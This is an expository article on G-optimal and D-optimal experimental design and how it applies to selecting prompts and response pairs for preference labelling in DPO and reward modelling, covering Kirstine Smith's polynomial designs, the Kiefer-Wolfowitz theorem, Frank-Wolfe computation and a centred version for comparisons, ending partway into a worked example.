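# G-optimal experimental design for choosing prompts and responses in preference data collection

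## What is being chosen when preference data are collected?

Experimental design is the part of statistics about choosing which measurements to make when each one takes time or money. A G-optimal design, a classical tool in this field, divides up the measurements so that the least certain prediction is as certain as possible. In the last few years, researchers have applied this tool to language models, particularly to preference data, which are judgments of the form "this answer is better than that one" that developers use to align a model with what people want.

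Each comparison in a preference dataset consists of a prompt (the input to a language model), two responses the model could produce for that prompt, and a judge's label identifying the better response. Experimental design for preference data concerns how to choose the prompt and the two responses before the judge sees them.

### The labelling pipeline

A developer usually starts from a language model already trained on good example answers. For each prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(a|x) to every possible response a. A model viewed this way is called a policy, and the starting policy is written π₀.

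*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure. The developer takes a set of prompts, samples two responses to each from π₀, and asks a person to pick the better one. Each prompt x yields a triple (x, a⁺, a⁻), with a⁺ the preferred response and a⁻ the rejected one. The developer can train the policy directly on these triples, or first fit a reward model to them, a separate network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to make the policy produce higher-scoring responses. Judges compare responses rather than grade them because people typically find relative judgments easier and make them more reliably (Zhao and Jun, 2026, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*).

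*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers commonly sample perhaps a dozen or a few dozen responses per prompt, varying the temperature (the setting that controls randomness), and then pick two at random for labelling. Scheid and colleagues think this is careless and throws away information the pool of responses could have supplied.

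The choice of what to label matters more because human labels are expensive. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that a human-labelled sample costs about $1.30 to $1.55, by dividing an earlier dataset's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by its roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Having one model write the responses and another judge them cost one to two cents per pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower range for its own annotation, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, but time was also a constraint. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, and a team of fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons would take 33 to 50 weeks. Labelling presumably costs more and takes longer when the judge has to be a doctor.

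An AI judge can label preferences in place of human annotators. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does this in its experiments, selecting response pairs and then querying a large language model for the labels. The drawback is bias, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines as any difference between the AI judge's preference probabilities and people's. Buying more AI labels does not reduce that difference. The case for choosing comparisons carefully therefore depends on who judges. With an AI judge, a pair of responses and its label together cost a cent or two, so a developer might reasonably buy more of both instead of selecting carefully. Selection matters more with human judges, because labels are scarce even though responses are nearly free.

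In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) propose generating a large pool of responses and labeling only a few of the possible pairs. In one experiment, they sampled 8 responses to each of 175 prompts. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so there were 4,900 possible comparisons, of which they used 175, one per prompt. They also tried choosing among prompts, with two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and a budget for only 175 of those pairs.

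### From rewards to a target policy

Choosing comparisons well requires some model of how labels arise. Most of the work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response an unobserved number r(x,a), its reward, and sets the chance that a judge prefers a¹ to a² at

P(a¹ ≻ a² | x) = σ(r(x,a¹) − r(x,a²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so when two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Labels are assumed to be noisy, so one label on a close pair is weak evidence about which response is better.

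The model is convenient but can be wrong. Suppose people prefer response A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Under the model, both reward gaps are about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 75%, no set of rewards fits all three preferences, even though the ranking of A, B and C is consistent. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that the log-odds of preference must sum to zero around every triangle of responses to a prompt. When this condition fails, a bigger network doesn't help, because the error comes from giving each response a single score.

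Suppose the rewards exist, though. Developers still do not usually want a policy that produces the highest-reward response every time. The standard objective is expected reward minus γ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π₀, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward estimates are accurate, and it keeps the answers varied. The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

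π*(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) exp(r(x,a)/γ).

This is the target policy. It multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with reward, then rescales the results so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as typical values of γ. With γ = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by e^(1/0.1) = e^10, or about 22,000. If π₀ produces a response once in a million tries, and its only competitor is a common response with a reward lower by 1, the rare response has a probability of about 2% under π*. With γ = 0.05, that probability rises to more than 99%. The target π* can therefore concentrate on responses that π₀ would almost never produce, a difficulty known as coverage.

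Nobody can compute π* from the formula directly. The rewards are unknown, and the rescaling constant, Z(x), is a sum over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets around both problems with a bit of algebra. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,a) = γ ln(π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + γ ln Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the term drops out, and the preference probabilities depend on nothing but π* and π₀. The DPO loss puts a trainable policy π where π* stood and sums over the labelled comparisons:

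L(π) = −Σ ln σ( γ ln(π(a⁺|x)/π₀(a⁺|x)) − γ ln(π(a⁻|x)/π₀(a⁻|x)) ).

This is an ordinary classification loss. Each response has the score γ ln(π/π₀), and the difference between two scores predicts each label. Training adjusts π until the predicted probabilities match how often the judges prefer each response. With enough comparisons, the score differences in the best fit equal the true reward differences. This leaves one unknown per prompt, a constant that could be added to every score. The probabilities for a prompt must sum to one, which fixes the constant and leaves π* as the only candidate. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the developer does not need to know the corresponding constant in the true reward, which comparisons cannot identify, because two reward functions that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

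The argument assumes that Bradley-Terry holds, that the family of policies being trained contains π*, and that the comparisons are varied enough to separate the candidates. Wills and colleagues also point out that correctly predicting a label under DPO means only that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher than it was under π₀, so both responses may have become less probable.

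### Comparisons as differences between feature vectors

Language models have billions of parameters, far too many for exact design calculations, so the theory works with a simplified policy. It represents each response to a prompt by a feature vector φ(x,a), a list of d numbers, and assumes that reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Scheid and colleagues suggest taking the vector from a text encoder, or from the starting network with its last layer removed. The corresponding family of policies is the linear softmax policy,

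π_θ(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) exp(θᵀφ(x,a)),

where θ is a list of d weights and θᵀφ is the weighted sum. Setting θ to zero gives back the starting model. If reward really is linear in the features, some set of weights θ* gives exactly the target policy.

Now put this policy into the DPO loss. For any response, ln(π_θ/π₀) equals θᵀφ(x,a) minus a rescaling term that depends only on the prompt. Subtract the same expression for the other response and the rescaling term disappears. The predicted preference is

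P(a¹ ≻ a² | x) = σ( γ θᵀ(φ(x,a¹) − φ(x,a²)) ).

That is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the difference between two feature vectors as its input. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe linear preferences the same way.

Suppose the features are whether the prompt is medical, whether the response cites a source, and the response's length in hundreds of words. Two responses to a medical prompt might have the vectors (1, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 1, −1), so the label is evidence about how judges weigh a citation against an extra hundred words. The first entry is zero for every possible pair because both responses share the prompt, so no number of comparisons can provide evidence about the first weight. This doesn't matter, because a feature common to all responses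 to a prompt cannot change which of them gets more probability.

The prompt can still affect the comparison through its interactions with the response. In a synthetic test, Han and colleagues build each feature vector from numbers describing the prompt, numbers describing the response, and the products of the two. Subtracting the vectors of two responses to the same prompt cancels the prompt numbers but not the products. A fitted model can therefore give a citation more weight in a medical answer than in a joke.

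When two responses are nearly identical, their difference is close to zero and their label is close to a coin flip whatever the weights are, so the label provides little information about the weights. Scheid and colleagues give the example of two excellent responses that are close together in feature space. Comparing one of them with a distant, worse response is more informative than comparing the two with each other. Showing judges the best responses is therefore a different goal from learning the most from their labels.

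The linear assumption may not hold well for a real model. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) justifies a similar assumption by linearising the DPO objective at the network's last layer. But training often updates the earlier layers too, which changes the features while the design is still based on the old ones.

### Fixed designs and adaptive rules

A design is a probability distribution over prompts and pairs of responses that specifies how often each possible comparison goes to the judge. A developer with a budget for n labels draws n comparisons from it. The usual pipeline already uses a design, though nobody has optimised it. It samples prompts at their frequency in the collection and draws both responses from π₀.

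A developer can compute a fixed design before collecting any labels, because the difference vectors depend only on the prompts and responses. Scheid et al. and Han et al. both do this because human labelling runs in batches, and waiting for each label before choosing the next comparison is impractical.

An adaptive rule uses the labels collected so far to choose what to label next. In the version that Zhao and Jun study, the learner picks a pair or a batch of pairs, gets the labels, refits θ to all the data so far, and repeats. If early labels leave no doubt that A beats B, an adaptive rule can drop that pair and spend the money on a near-tie, even if the size of the gap between A and B is still uncertain. A fixed design cannot do this. On-policy training, where each new batch of responses comes from the current version of the model, is also adaptive, because earlier labels have shaped that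 model.

The two can also be combined. Kim and colleagues draw half of each batch from the current model and half from a distribution that they compute once, before training starts. Computing such a distribution requires a criterion that uses only feature vectors, because no labels are available yet. One such criterion is the largest prediction variance, meaning the uncertainty of the fitted value at the worst-determined point.

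## What is a G-optimal design?

Optimal design began with numerical measurements, such as a field's yield after a known dose of fertiliser. The theory is easiest to follow in that setting, so suppose for now that a judge scores each response numerically instead of comparing two responses. Each score contains some error, and the aim is to estimate the d weights that turn a response's features into its reward.

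### Where the prediction variance comes from

Measurement i has a known feature vector φᵢ and produces the result

yᵢ = θᵀφᵢ + eᵢ,

where θ holds the unknown weights and eᵢ is random error. The errors average zero, are independent of one another, and all have the same variance s². Least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared gaps between measured and fitted values as small as possible. After n measurements the solution is

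θ̂ = (Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ.

The outer product φφᵀ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the jth feature times the kth. Substituting the formula for yᵢ into the solution gives the estimation error, θ̂ − θ = (Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φᵢeᵢ. The covariance matrix of this error is s²(Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

Now let a design ξ send a share ξ(φ) of the n measurements to each point φ. The sum of outer products is then n times their average under the design. This average is the information matrix:

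M = Σ ξ(φ) φφᵀ.

The estimated weights therefore have covariance (s²/n)M⁻¹, and the fitted value θ̂ᵀφ at any point φ has variance

(s²/n) · φᵀM⁻¹φ.

The last factor, v(φ) = φᵀM⁻¹φ, is the prediction variance up to noise level and sample size. It doesn't depend on the results or the true weights, so the design can be fixed before any data is collected. Doubling n halves the prediction variance at every point, while the design determines how the variance is distributed across points.

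Suppose there are only two possible measurements, with feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each gives evidence about a single weight. If 90% of the budget goes to the first, M has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and the two prediction variances are 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 and 1/0.1 = 10. An even split makes both variances 2.

### Three ways to make a matrix small

A good design makes M⁻¹ small, but the size of a matrix can be measured in different ways. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance over all the points where predictions matter, g(ξ) = max v(φ). A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the confidence region around the estimated weights because that volume is proportional to 1/√det M. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of M⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is proportional to the total variance of the d estimated weights.

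The A criterion depends on the features' units, which is a drawback when the features have no natural ones. For example, measuring length in thousands of words instead of hundreds makes the weight on length ten times larger and the variance of its estimate a hundred times larger. The A-optimal design then shifts towards measuring the effect of length, although the problem is the same. The G- and D-optimal designs do not change. If an invertible matrix B turns every φ into Bφ, then M becomes BMBᵀ, so every prediction variance stays the same and the determinant changes by the factor (det B)² for every design. This matters for language models because a text encoder's outputs have no particular scale.

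### Kirstine Smith's polynomials

The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith was the first to work out designs of this kind, in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values of an Observed Polynomial Function* (1918). She wanted to fit a polynomial of degree k to noisy measurements taken at chosen values of x between −1 and 1. She looked for the arrangement of measurements that minimizes the maximum standard deviation of the fitted curve over that range. Statisticians now call this criterion G-optimality. The G stands for "global", according to Sharon Lohr's *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer* (2025).

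For a straight line, half the measurements should go to each end. The quadratic is more interesting. Its feature vector is φ(x) = (1, x, x²), so d = 3. Put a third of the measurements at each of −1, 0 and 1. Then

M = [1, 0, 2/3; 0, 2/3, 0; 2/3, 0, 2/3],

with semicolons separating the rows. Inverting this matrix gives

v(x) = 3 − 4.5x²(1 − x²).

The subtracted term is never negative on the range, so the variance is at most 3. It equals 3 only at −1, 0 and 1, and falls as low as 1.875 between those points.

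The obvious alternative is to spread the measurements evenly. With a uniform design the variance is

v(x) = 2.25 − 4.5x² + 11.25x⁴.

For a quadratic, the uniform design's prediction variance is 2.25 in the middle of the range but 9 at the ends, where the fitted curve has data on only one side. The uniform design would need three times as many measurements to match the three-point design's maximum variance. Smith showed that for a polynomial of degree k, the uniform design has variance (k + 1)² at the ends, while the lowest achievable maximum is k + 1, so the ratio between them grows with the degree.

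The uniform design also has a higher average variance over the range, at 3 compared with 2.4 for the three-point design.

Smith found the best arrangement for every degree up to six. For degree k, it splits the measurements equally among k + 1 points, including both ends of the range. The points for a cubic are ±1 and about ±0.447, and those for degree six are 0, ±0.469, ±0.830 and ±1. She suspected that the pattern continued but did not prove it, because the algebra was already laborious.

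Smith also acknowledged that such designs measure at just enough points to fit a curve of the assumed form, which leaves no data for checking that form. For example, x and x³ are equal at −1, 0 and 1, so no number of measurements at those three points could distinguish a cubic term from a linear one. As a compromise, she spread some measurements over the range and clustered the rest at the ends. With half spread evenly and a quarter at each end, her formulas for the quadratic give a largest variance of about 3.86. That seems to me a modest increase over the optimal design, and worth accepting to be able to notice that the curve has the wrong shape.

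The four designs below all fit the same quadratic. The second is the A-optimal one.

| Design for the quadratic | Largest prediction variance | det M | Trace of M⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 at each of −1, 0, 1 | 3 | 0.148 | 9 |
| 1/4 at −1, 1/2 at 0, 1/4 at 1 | 4 | 0.125 | 8 |
| Half spread evenly, 1/4 at each end | 3.86 | 0.104 | 11.8 |
| All spread evenly | 9 | 0.030 | 16.5 |

The A-optimal design estimates the three weights with slightly lower total variance, but it samples the ends of the range too little. It is no coincidence that the first design is best on both the largest variance and the determinant.

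### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

Smith's paper went largely unnoticed for forty years, by Lohr's account, until interest in the problem revived in the late 1950s. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz then proved the central result of the field in a four-page paper, *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1960). Take a closed and bounded set of feature vectors that spans all d dimensions. For any design ξ with an invertible information matrix, these three conditions are equivalent:

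1. ξ is D-optimal: it maximises det M.
2. ξ is G-optimal: it minimises the largest prediction variance.
3. The largest prediction variance under ξ equals d.

Several designs can be optimal, but they all have the same information matrix. For instance, if the candidate points form the unit circle, three, four or five equally spaced points with equal weights are all optimal designs. Each has M equal to half the identity matrix, so the prediction variance is 2 at every point on the circle.

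The proof is short. It starts from the average prediction variance at the places where the design takes its measurements. A number equals its own trace, and the trace of a product does not change when the factors rotate, so φᵀM⁻¹φ = tr(M⁻¹φφᵀ). Averaging over the design gives

Σ ξ(φ) v(φ) = tr(M⁻¹ Σ ξ(φ) φφᵀ) = tr(M⁻¹M) = d.

The average is d for every design. The largest variance cannot be lower than the average, so it is at least d, and any design whose largest variance equals d is G-optimal. Condition 3 therefore implies condition 2. Smith made this half of the argument in 1918 for polynomials, where d = k + 1.

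It remains to show that some design reaches d. Take a D-optimal design, which exists because the set of feature vectors is closed and bounded. Shift a small share α of the measurements onto one point φ, scaling everything else down to make room. The information matrix becomes (1 − α)M + αφφᵀ. The derivative of log det M along a change Δ is tr(M⁻¹Δ), and here Δ = φφᵀ − M, so at α = 0 the logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate

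tr(M⁻¹φφᵀ) − tr(M⁻¹M) = v(φ) − d.

A design that satisfies condition 1 has the largest possible determinant. If any point had v(φ) > d, shifting some weight there would raise the determinant, so v(φ) ≤ d at every point. The maximum of v(φ) cannot be below d, so it equals d, and condition 1 implies condition 3. The smallest achievable maximum is therefore d. Every G-optimal design attains it, so condition 2 also implies condition 3.

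The last step goes from condition 3 back to condition 1. The logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of the matrix, so it never rises above its tangent. For any rival design η with information matrix M′,

log det M′ ≤ log det M + Σ η(φ) v(φ) − d.

If v(φ) ≤ d everywhere, the sum is at most d, and the rival's determinant is no larger. Strict concavity also makes the optimal matrix unique, because the average of two different matrices with the same maximal determinant would have a larger determinant.

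*Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes the result as a link between two kinds of accuracy. The D criterion concerns the accuracy of the weights, and the G criterion that of the predictions. The same design is best under both criteria, but they can rank other designs differently. In the table above, the G criterion prefers the third design to the second because its largest variance is lower, while the D criterion prefers the second because its determinant is higher.

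The theorem also makes it easy to check whether a design is optimal without comparing it with every other design. If v(φ) does not exceed d at any candidate point, the design is optimal. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) presents the theorem mainly as a test of this kind. When a design fails the test, the ratio g/d is the factor by which it needs more measurements than an optimal design to reach the same worst-case accuracy. For the uniform quadratic design, that factor is 9/3 = 3.

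The proof relies on equal noise at every point, but the noise in preference labels varies. Smith found that her lower bound was no longer enough to determine the best design when the noise varied over the range. Comparisons also involve only differences between responses to the same prompt. For that case, Kim and colleagues prove a version of the theorem with features centred within each prompt.

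### How few points a design needs

The average of v over the design is d, and under an optimal design v is never above d, so v must equal d at every point that receives weight. Statisticians call these points the support of the design. In the quadratic example they are −1, 0 and 1, the three points where the variance curve touches 3.

The vectors z with zᵀM⁻¹z ≤ d form an ellipsoid centred at the origin. For an optimal design, it is the smallest such ellipsoid by volume that contains every candidate point, and the support lies on its surface. Points inside the ellipsoid get no measurements, because measurements at the surface already determine their values accurately.

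The support never needs more than d(d+1)/2 points, however many candidates there are. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 separate entries, so each outer product φφᵀ is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and M is a weighted average of such points. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average in m dimensions needs at most m + 1 points. The outer products of all support points also satisfy the linear equation v(φ) = d, which removes one dimension and reduces the bound from d(d+1)/2 + 1 to d(d+1)/2.

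For a quadratic, the bound is 6 points, but 3 are enough. Polynomials are a favourable case. In *Spacing of Information in Polynomial Regression*, de la Garza (1954) showed that any arrangement of measurements for a polynomial of degree k can be replaced by one that uses only k + 1 distinct points, stays within the same range, and gives the estimated coefficients the same covariance matrix.

A design needs at least d points, because M is not invertible with fewer. When a design uses exactly d points, the variance at each one is 1 divided by its weight. In an optimal design, these variances must all equal d, so each point has a weight of 1/d. If an optimal design uses more than d points, each point's weight is still at most 1/d, because a point with weight w always has a variance of at most 1/w.

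With 100 features the general bound is 5,050 points, which could be more than the whole labelling budget. A slightly worse design can use far fewer points. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses a design whose largest variance is at most 2d and whose support has at most 4d log log d + 16 points. That is about 627 points for 100 features and about 7,750 for 1,000 features, where the bound for an exactly optimal design is 500,500. The smaller design needs at most twice as many measurements to guarantee the same largest variance as an optimal one.

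Lattimore and colleagues also show that such a design limits the error when the linear model is somewhat wrong. Suppose the true reward differs from the best linear formula by at most δ at every point. Least squares can then make errors larger than δ even without random noise, because it fits the deviations at the measured points and extends them to the others. With their near-optimal design, the error at any point is at most δ(1 + √(2d)). For 100 features this is about 15δ, which is a large multiple, but the bound holds for all candidates, including those nobody measured. They also prove that for some sets of features, getting the error close to δ would require measuring a number of points that grows exponentially with d.

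### Computing a design with Frank-Wolfe

Maximising log det M over designs is a concave problem, so every local maximum is also a global one. The problem is usually solved with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which adjusts the weight of one point at a time. The algorithm uses a step from the proof of the theorem, where moving weight to a point with v(φ) > d raises the determinant.

1. Start with any design whose information matrix is invertible.
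2. Compute v(φ) for every candidate, and find the point with the largest value, g.
3. Stop if g is close enough to d.
4. Otherwise set α = (g/d − 1)/(g − 1), multiply every weight by 1 − α, and add α to the weight of the point found in step 2.
5. Return to step 2.

The formula for α gives the best possible step towards the chosen point. After a shift of size α, the determinant is its old value times

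(1 − α)^(d−1) · (1 + α(g − 1)).

Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives the α in step 4. Scheid and colleagues use the same procedure to design comparisons for reward modelling, and find the best α by searching along the line between the old design and the new point. They also add a small multiple of the identity matrix to M so that M is invertible from the start.

The run below applies the algorithm to the quadratic, with −1, 0 and 1 as the only candidates. It starts from a deliberately poor design that puts 98% of the weight on −1 and 1% on each of the other two points. With three features and three points, each point's variance is 1 divided by its weight. At the start, 0 and 1 therefore tie for the highest variance, at 100, and the algorithm takes 0 first.

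| Step | Weight on −1 | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Largest variance | det M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 100 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.333 | 0.007 | 148.5 | 0.0059 |
| 2 | 0.443 | 0.224 | 0.333 | 4.47 | 0.1321 |
| 3 | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 3.49 | 0.1452 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 3.21 | 0.1475 |
| 5 | 0.344 | 0.333 | 0.323 | 3.10 | 0.1480 |

In the first step, g = 100 gives α = (100/3 − 1)/99, or about 0.327. The weight on 0 rises to a third, and every other weight shrinks by about a third. This includes the already tiny weight on 1, so the variance there rises from 100 to 148.5. The largest variance therefore increases, even though the determinant grows about fifteenfold. The second step adds weight to 1, and the largest variance drops to about 4.5. After five steps it is within 4% of the optimum.

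The determinant rises at every step because the step size maximises it. The largest variance, g, may rise at some steps, though it approaches d in the end. The latest design therefore may not have the lowest g so far, and anyone who stops the algorithm early should check g at the design they keep.

Each step adds at most one new point to the support, which is why approximate designs can have so few support points. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification in Structured Bandits* (2021), which is about finding the best of many options in a limited number of tries, uses this algorithm for G-optimal design. From a well-chosen start, on the order of d log log d steps are enough to bring the largest variance down to 2d. Lattimore and colleagues cite a method that takes roughly kd² operations for k candidates. With 100,000 candidates and 1,000 features, that is about 10¹¹ operations, which is small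 compared with training a language model.

Frank-Wolfe is slower at removing bad points. It can shrink the weight of a useless starting point but never sets it to zero, unless a single step moves all the weight. *Improvements on removing non-optimal support points in D-optimum design algorithms* (2007) partly fixes this with a threshold computed from the current design and its largest variance g. Any candidate whose variance falls below the threshold cannot belong to an optimal design, so the algorithm can delete it while running, and later steps then need less computation.

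### From weights to whole measurements

A design specifies the fraction of measurements to take at each point, which may not correspond to a whole number of measurements. With 10 measurements and a weight of 1/3 on each of three points, the natural split is 4, 3 and 3. The largest variance, on the same scale as before, is then 10/3 instead of 3, which is 11% higher. With 100 measurements the split is 34, 33 and 33, and the increase is 1%. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that rounding an optimal design worsens both criteria by a factor of only 1 + O(1/n). They considered this important in practice because the optimal whole-number design is hard to find, changes with n, and differs between the D and G criteria.

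Rounding up is a simple method with a guarantee. If the support has m points, the method computes each point's share of n − m measurements and rounds it up to the next whole number. Rounding adds less than one measurement per point, so the total stays within n. Every point gets at least its share, so the worst-case variance is no larger than the design would give with n − m measurements.

The guarantee is only useful when m is well below n, so a small support helps. With 100 features and 3,000 labels, an exactly optimal design could have 5,050 support points, too many to measure each one even once. The near-optimal design has at most 627 points, which leaves at least 2,373 measurements to distribute, and its worst-case variance is at most about 2.5 times the ideal.

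Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) face the same constraint with preference data in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*. They use a D-optimal design to choose which pairs of options to show to people, such as electricity customers who could shift when they use their appliances. The design needs at most d(d+1)/2 distinct pairs, and the planner asks about them repeatedly. Their accuracy guarantee requires more than d(d+1)/2 queries, but it does not depend on the number of options. Repeating a question only helps if the errors in the answers are independent, so a judge who gives the same answer every time adds no information after the first answer.

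The experimenter can also draw the n measurements at random from the design, which is simpler but wasteful when n is small. In the quadratic example, 10 random draws have about a 5% chance of missing one of the three points, which makes it impossible to fit the curve. A University of Washington course problem describes a greedy method that selects whole measurements instead of fractions. It starts with 2d measurements picked at random, then repeatedly adds the candidate that most improves either the largest variance or the determinant of the whole collection. With this method, the theorem no longer provides a simple test of whether the result is the best possible for that n.

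## What changes when each measurement is a comparison?

Classical design theory assumes that each measurement gives the value at one point. A judge's label depends on the difference between the values at two points, the responses being compared. The difference between their feature vectors is z = φ(x,a¹) − φ(x,a²). A developer can apply the classical theory to these differences, which produces a design over pairs, or design a distribution over single responses and draw two of them independently for each comparison. The two approaches are easier to compare if we first treat every label as equally noisy and bring in the logistic model afterwards.

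### Designs over pairs

Take every pair of responses to the same prompt, for every prompt in the collection, and treat the difference vectors as the candidate measurements. A design ξ over pairs has the information matrix

M = Σ ξ(z) zzᵀ.

Swapping the two responses turns z into −z and leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so each pair needs to appear only once. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem applies unchanged, so the smallest achievable maximum prediction variance is d, and some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 pairs.

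The fitted value at z is the estimated difference in reward between two responses. A G-optimal design over pairs therefore limits the uncertainty of every reward difference within a prompt, including differences between responses that no judge compares. The target policy π* depends on the rewards only through these differences, so estimating them is enough.

With comparisons, d is the number of directions that the feature differences between responses span. Features that describe only the prompt cancel in these differences, so they have to be dropped first. The differences only have to span the remaining directions when pooled across all prompts, so one prompt can supply evidence about citations and another about length.

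An optimal pair design uses extreme contrasts. The function zᵀM⁻¹z is convex, so for any one prompt its maximum lies at pairs of responses on the outer corners of the set of feature vectors. A response whose features are an average of other responses' features never appears in the design. Extreme contrasts make sense if all labels are equally noisy, but the preferred response in those pairs may already be obvious.

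Using pairs can make the list of candidates longer. Twelve responses form 66 pairs, so 10,000 prompts with twelve responses each give 660,000 candidate pairs, compared with 120,000 single responses.

### Designs over single responses

The usual pipeline does not choose pairs. It draws two responses independently from π₀. To analyse such a procedure, fix a prompt and a distribution π over its responses, and let φ̄ be the average feature vector under π. For two independent draws, the expected outer product of the difference is

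E[(φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ] = 2E[φφᵀ] − 2φ̄φ̄ᵀ = 2V_x(π),

where V_x(π) is the covariance of the feature vectors for prompt x. The cross terms reduce to φ̄φ̄ᵀ because the draws are independent. Averaging over prompts gives an information matrix of 2V(π), twice the feature covariance. Kim and colleagues use this identity to convert errors in predicted preferences into errors in the weights.

The covariance has to be taken within each prompt. A dataset of recipes, legal questions and poems will have widely spread feature vectors overall, but if the two responses to each prompt are nearly the same, V(π) is still close to zero and the labels provide little information.

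This approach suits language models because any policy can serve as the design. The developer can also mix policies, for instance by drawing some responses from π₀ and others from a distribution chosen for its spread. But independent draws sometimes produce the same response twice, and the label on such a pair is useless.

### The centred theorem

The ordinary theorem does not apply directly to single responses, since the relevant matrix is a covariance and not an average outer product. Kim and colleagues prove a version that does. For one prompt, define the centred variance of response a under π as

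c(a) = (φ(a) − φ̄)ᵀ V_x(π)⁻¹ (φ(a) − φ̄).

It measures how uncertain the reward gap is between a and the average response under π. The theorem states that the smallest achievable value of the largest centred variance is again d:

min over π of max over a of c(a) = d.

The proof puts a 1 in front of every feature vector to get (1, φ(a)), which has d + 1 entries. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, some distribution π makes the largest prediction variance for these longer vectors equal to d + 1, and no distribution makes it smaller.

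The longer vectors' prediction variance turns out to be 1 + c(a). Kim and colleagues show this by inverting the information matrix in blocks, but a change of coordinates is quicker. Subtract φ̄ times the first entry from the other entries, which turns (1, φ(a)) into (1, φ(a) − φ̄). This is an invertible linear map, so it leaves every prediction variance unchanged. In the new coordinates the centred features average zero, so the information matrix splits into two blocks: the number 1, and the covariance V_x(π). Its inverse splits the same way, and the prediction variance is

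1·1·1 + (φ(a) − φ̄)ᵀ V_x(π)⁻¹ (φ(a) − φ̄) = 1 + c(a).

The smallest achievable maximum of 1 + c(a) is d + 1, so the smallest achievable maximum of c(a) is d.

Geometrically, an optimal design for uncentred features corresponds to the smallest ellipsoid centred at the origin that contains all the candidates. With the extra 1, the ellipsoid can be centred anywhere, and the smallest one is centred at φ̄. Adding the same vector to all of a prompt's responses shifts the ellipsoid by that vector and changes nothing else, as it should, because comparisons depend only on differences between responses.

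The centred theorem also limits the uncertainty of a comparison between any two responses. In the norm defined by V_x(π)⁻¹, each response is at most √d from the average, so two responses are at most 2√d apart. The squared distance is therefore at most 4d. The information matrix is twice the covariance, so we divide by 2 to get a bound of 2d. A pair design for the same prompt achieves d, so drawing both responses independently from the centred design needs at most twice as many labels as the best pair design to guarantee the same accuracy.

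The theorem requires the longer vectors to span d + 1 dimensions, so each prompt needs at least d + 1 affinely independent responses, meaning that no flat subspace of fewer than d dimensions contains them all. With two features, a prompt needs at least three responses that do not all lie on one line. With 768 features, a common size for text embeddings, each prompt would need at least 769 responses, but developers usually sample a few dozen at most.

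With fewer responses, the theorem still holds inside the smaller space they span. If a prompt has K affinely independent responses, the longer vectors are K independent points in K dimensions, and the optimal design gives each of them a weight of 1/K. So for a typical prompt with a dozen responses and hundreds of features, the optimal design is uniform sampling. A design can beat uniform sampling within a prompt only if the features are few or the responses many. Otherwise, the gains have to come from choosing between prompts or from pooling the pairs of all prompts in one design.

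### One prompt with three responses

A small example shows the size of these effects. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with feature vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two weights to estimate are the reward advantages of B and C over A.

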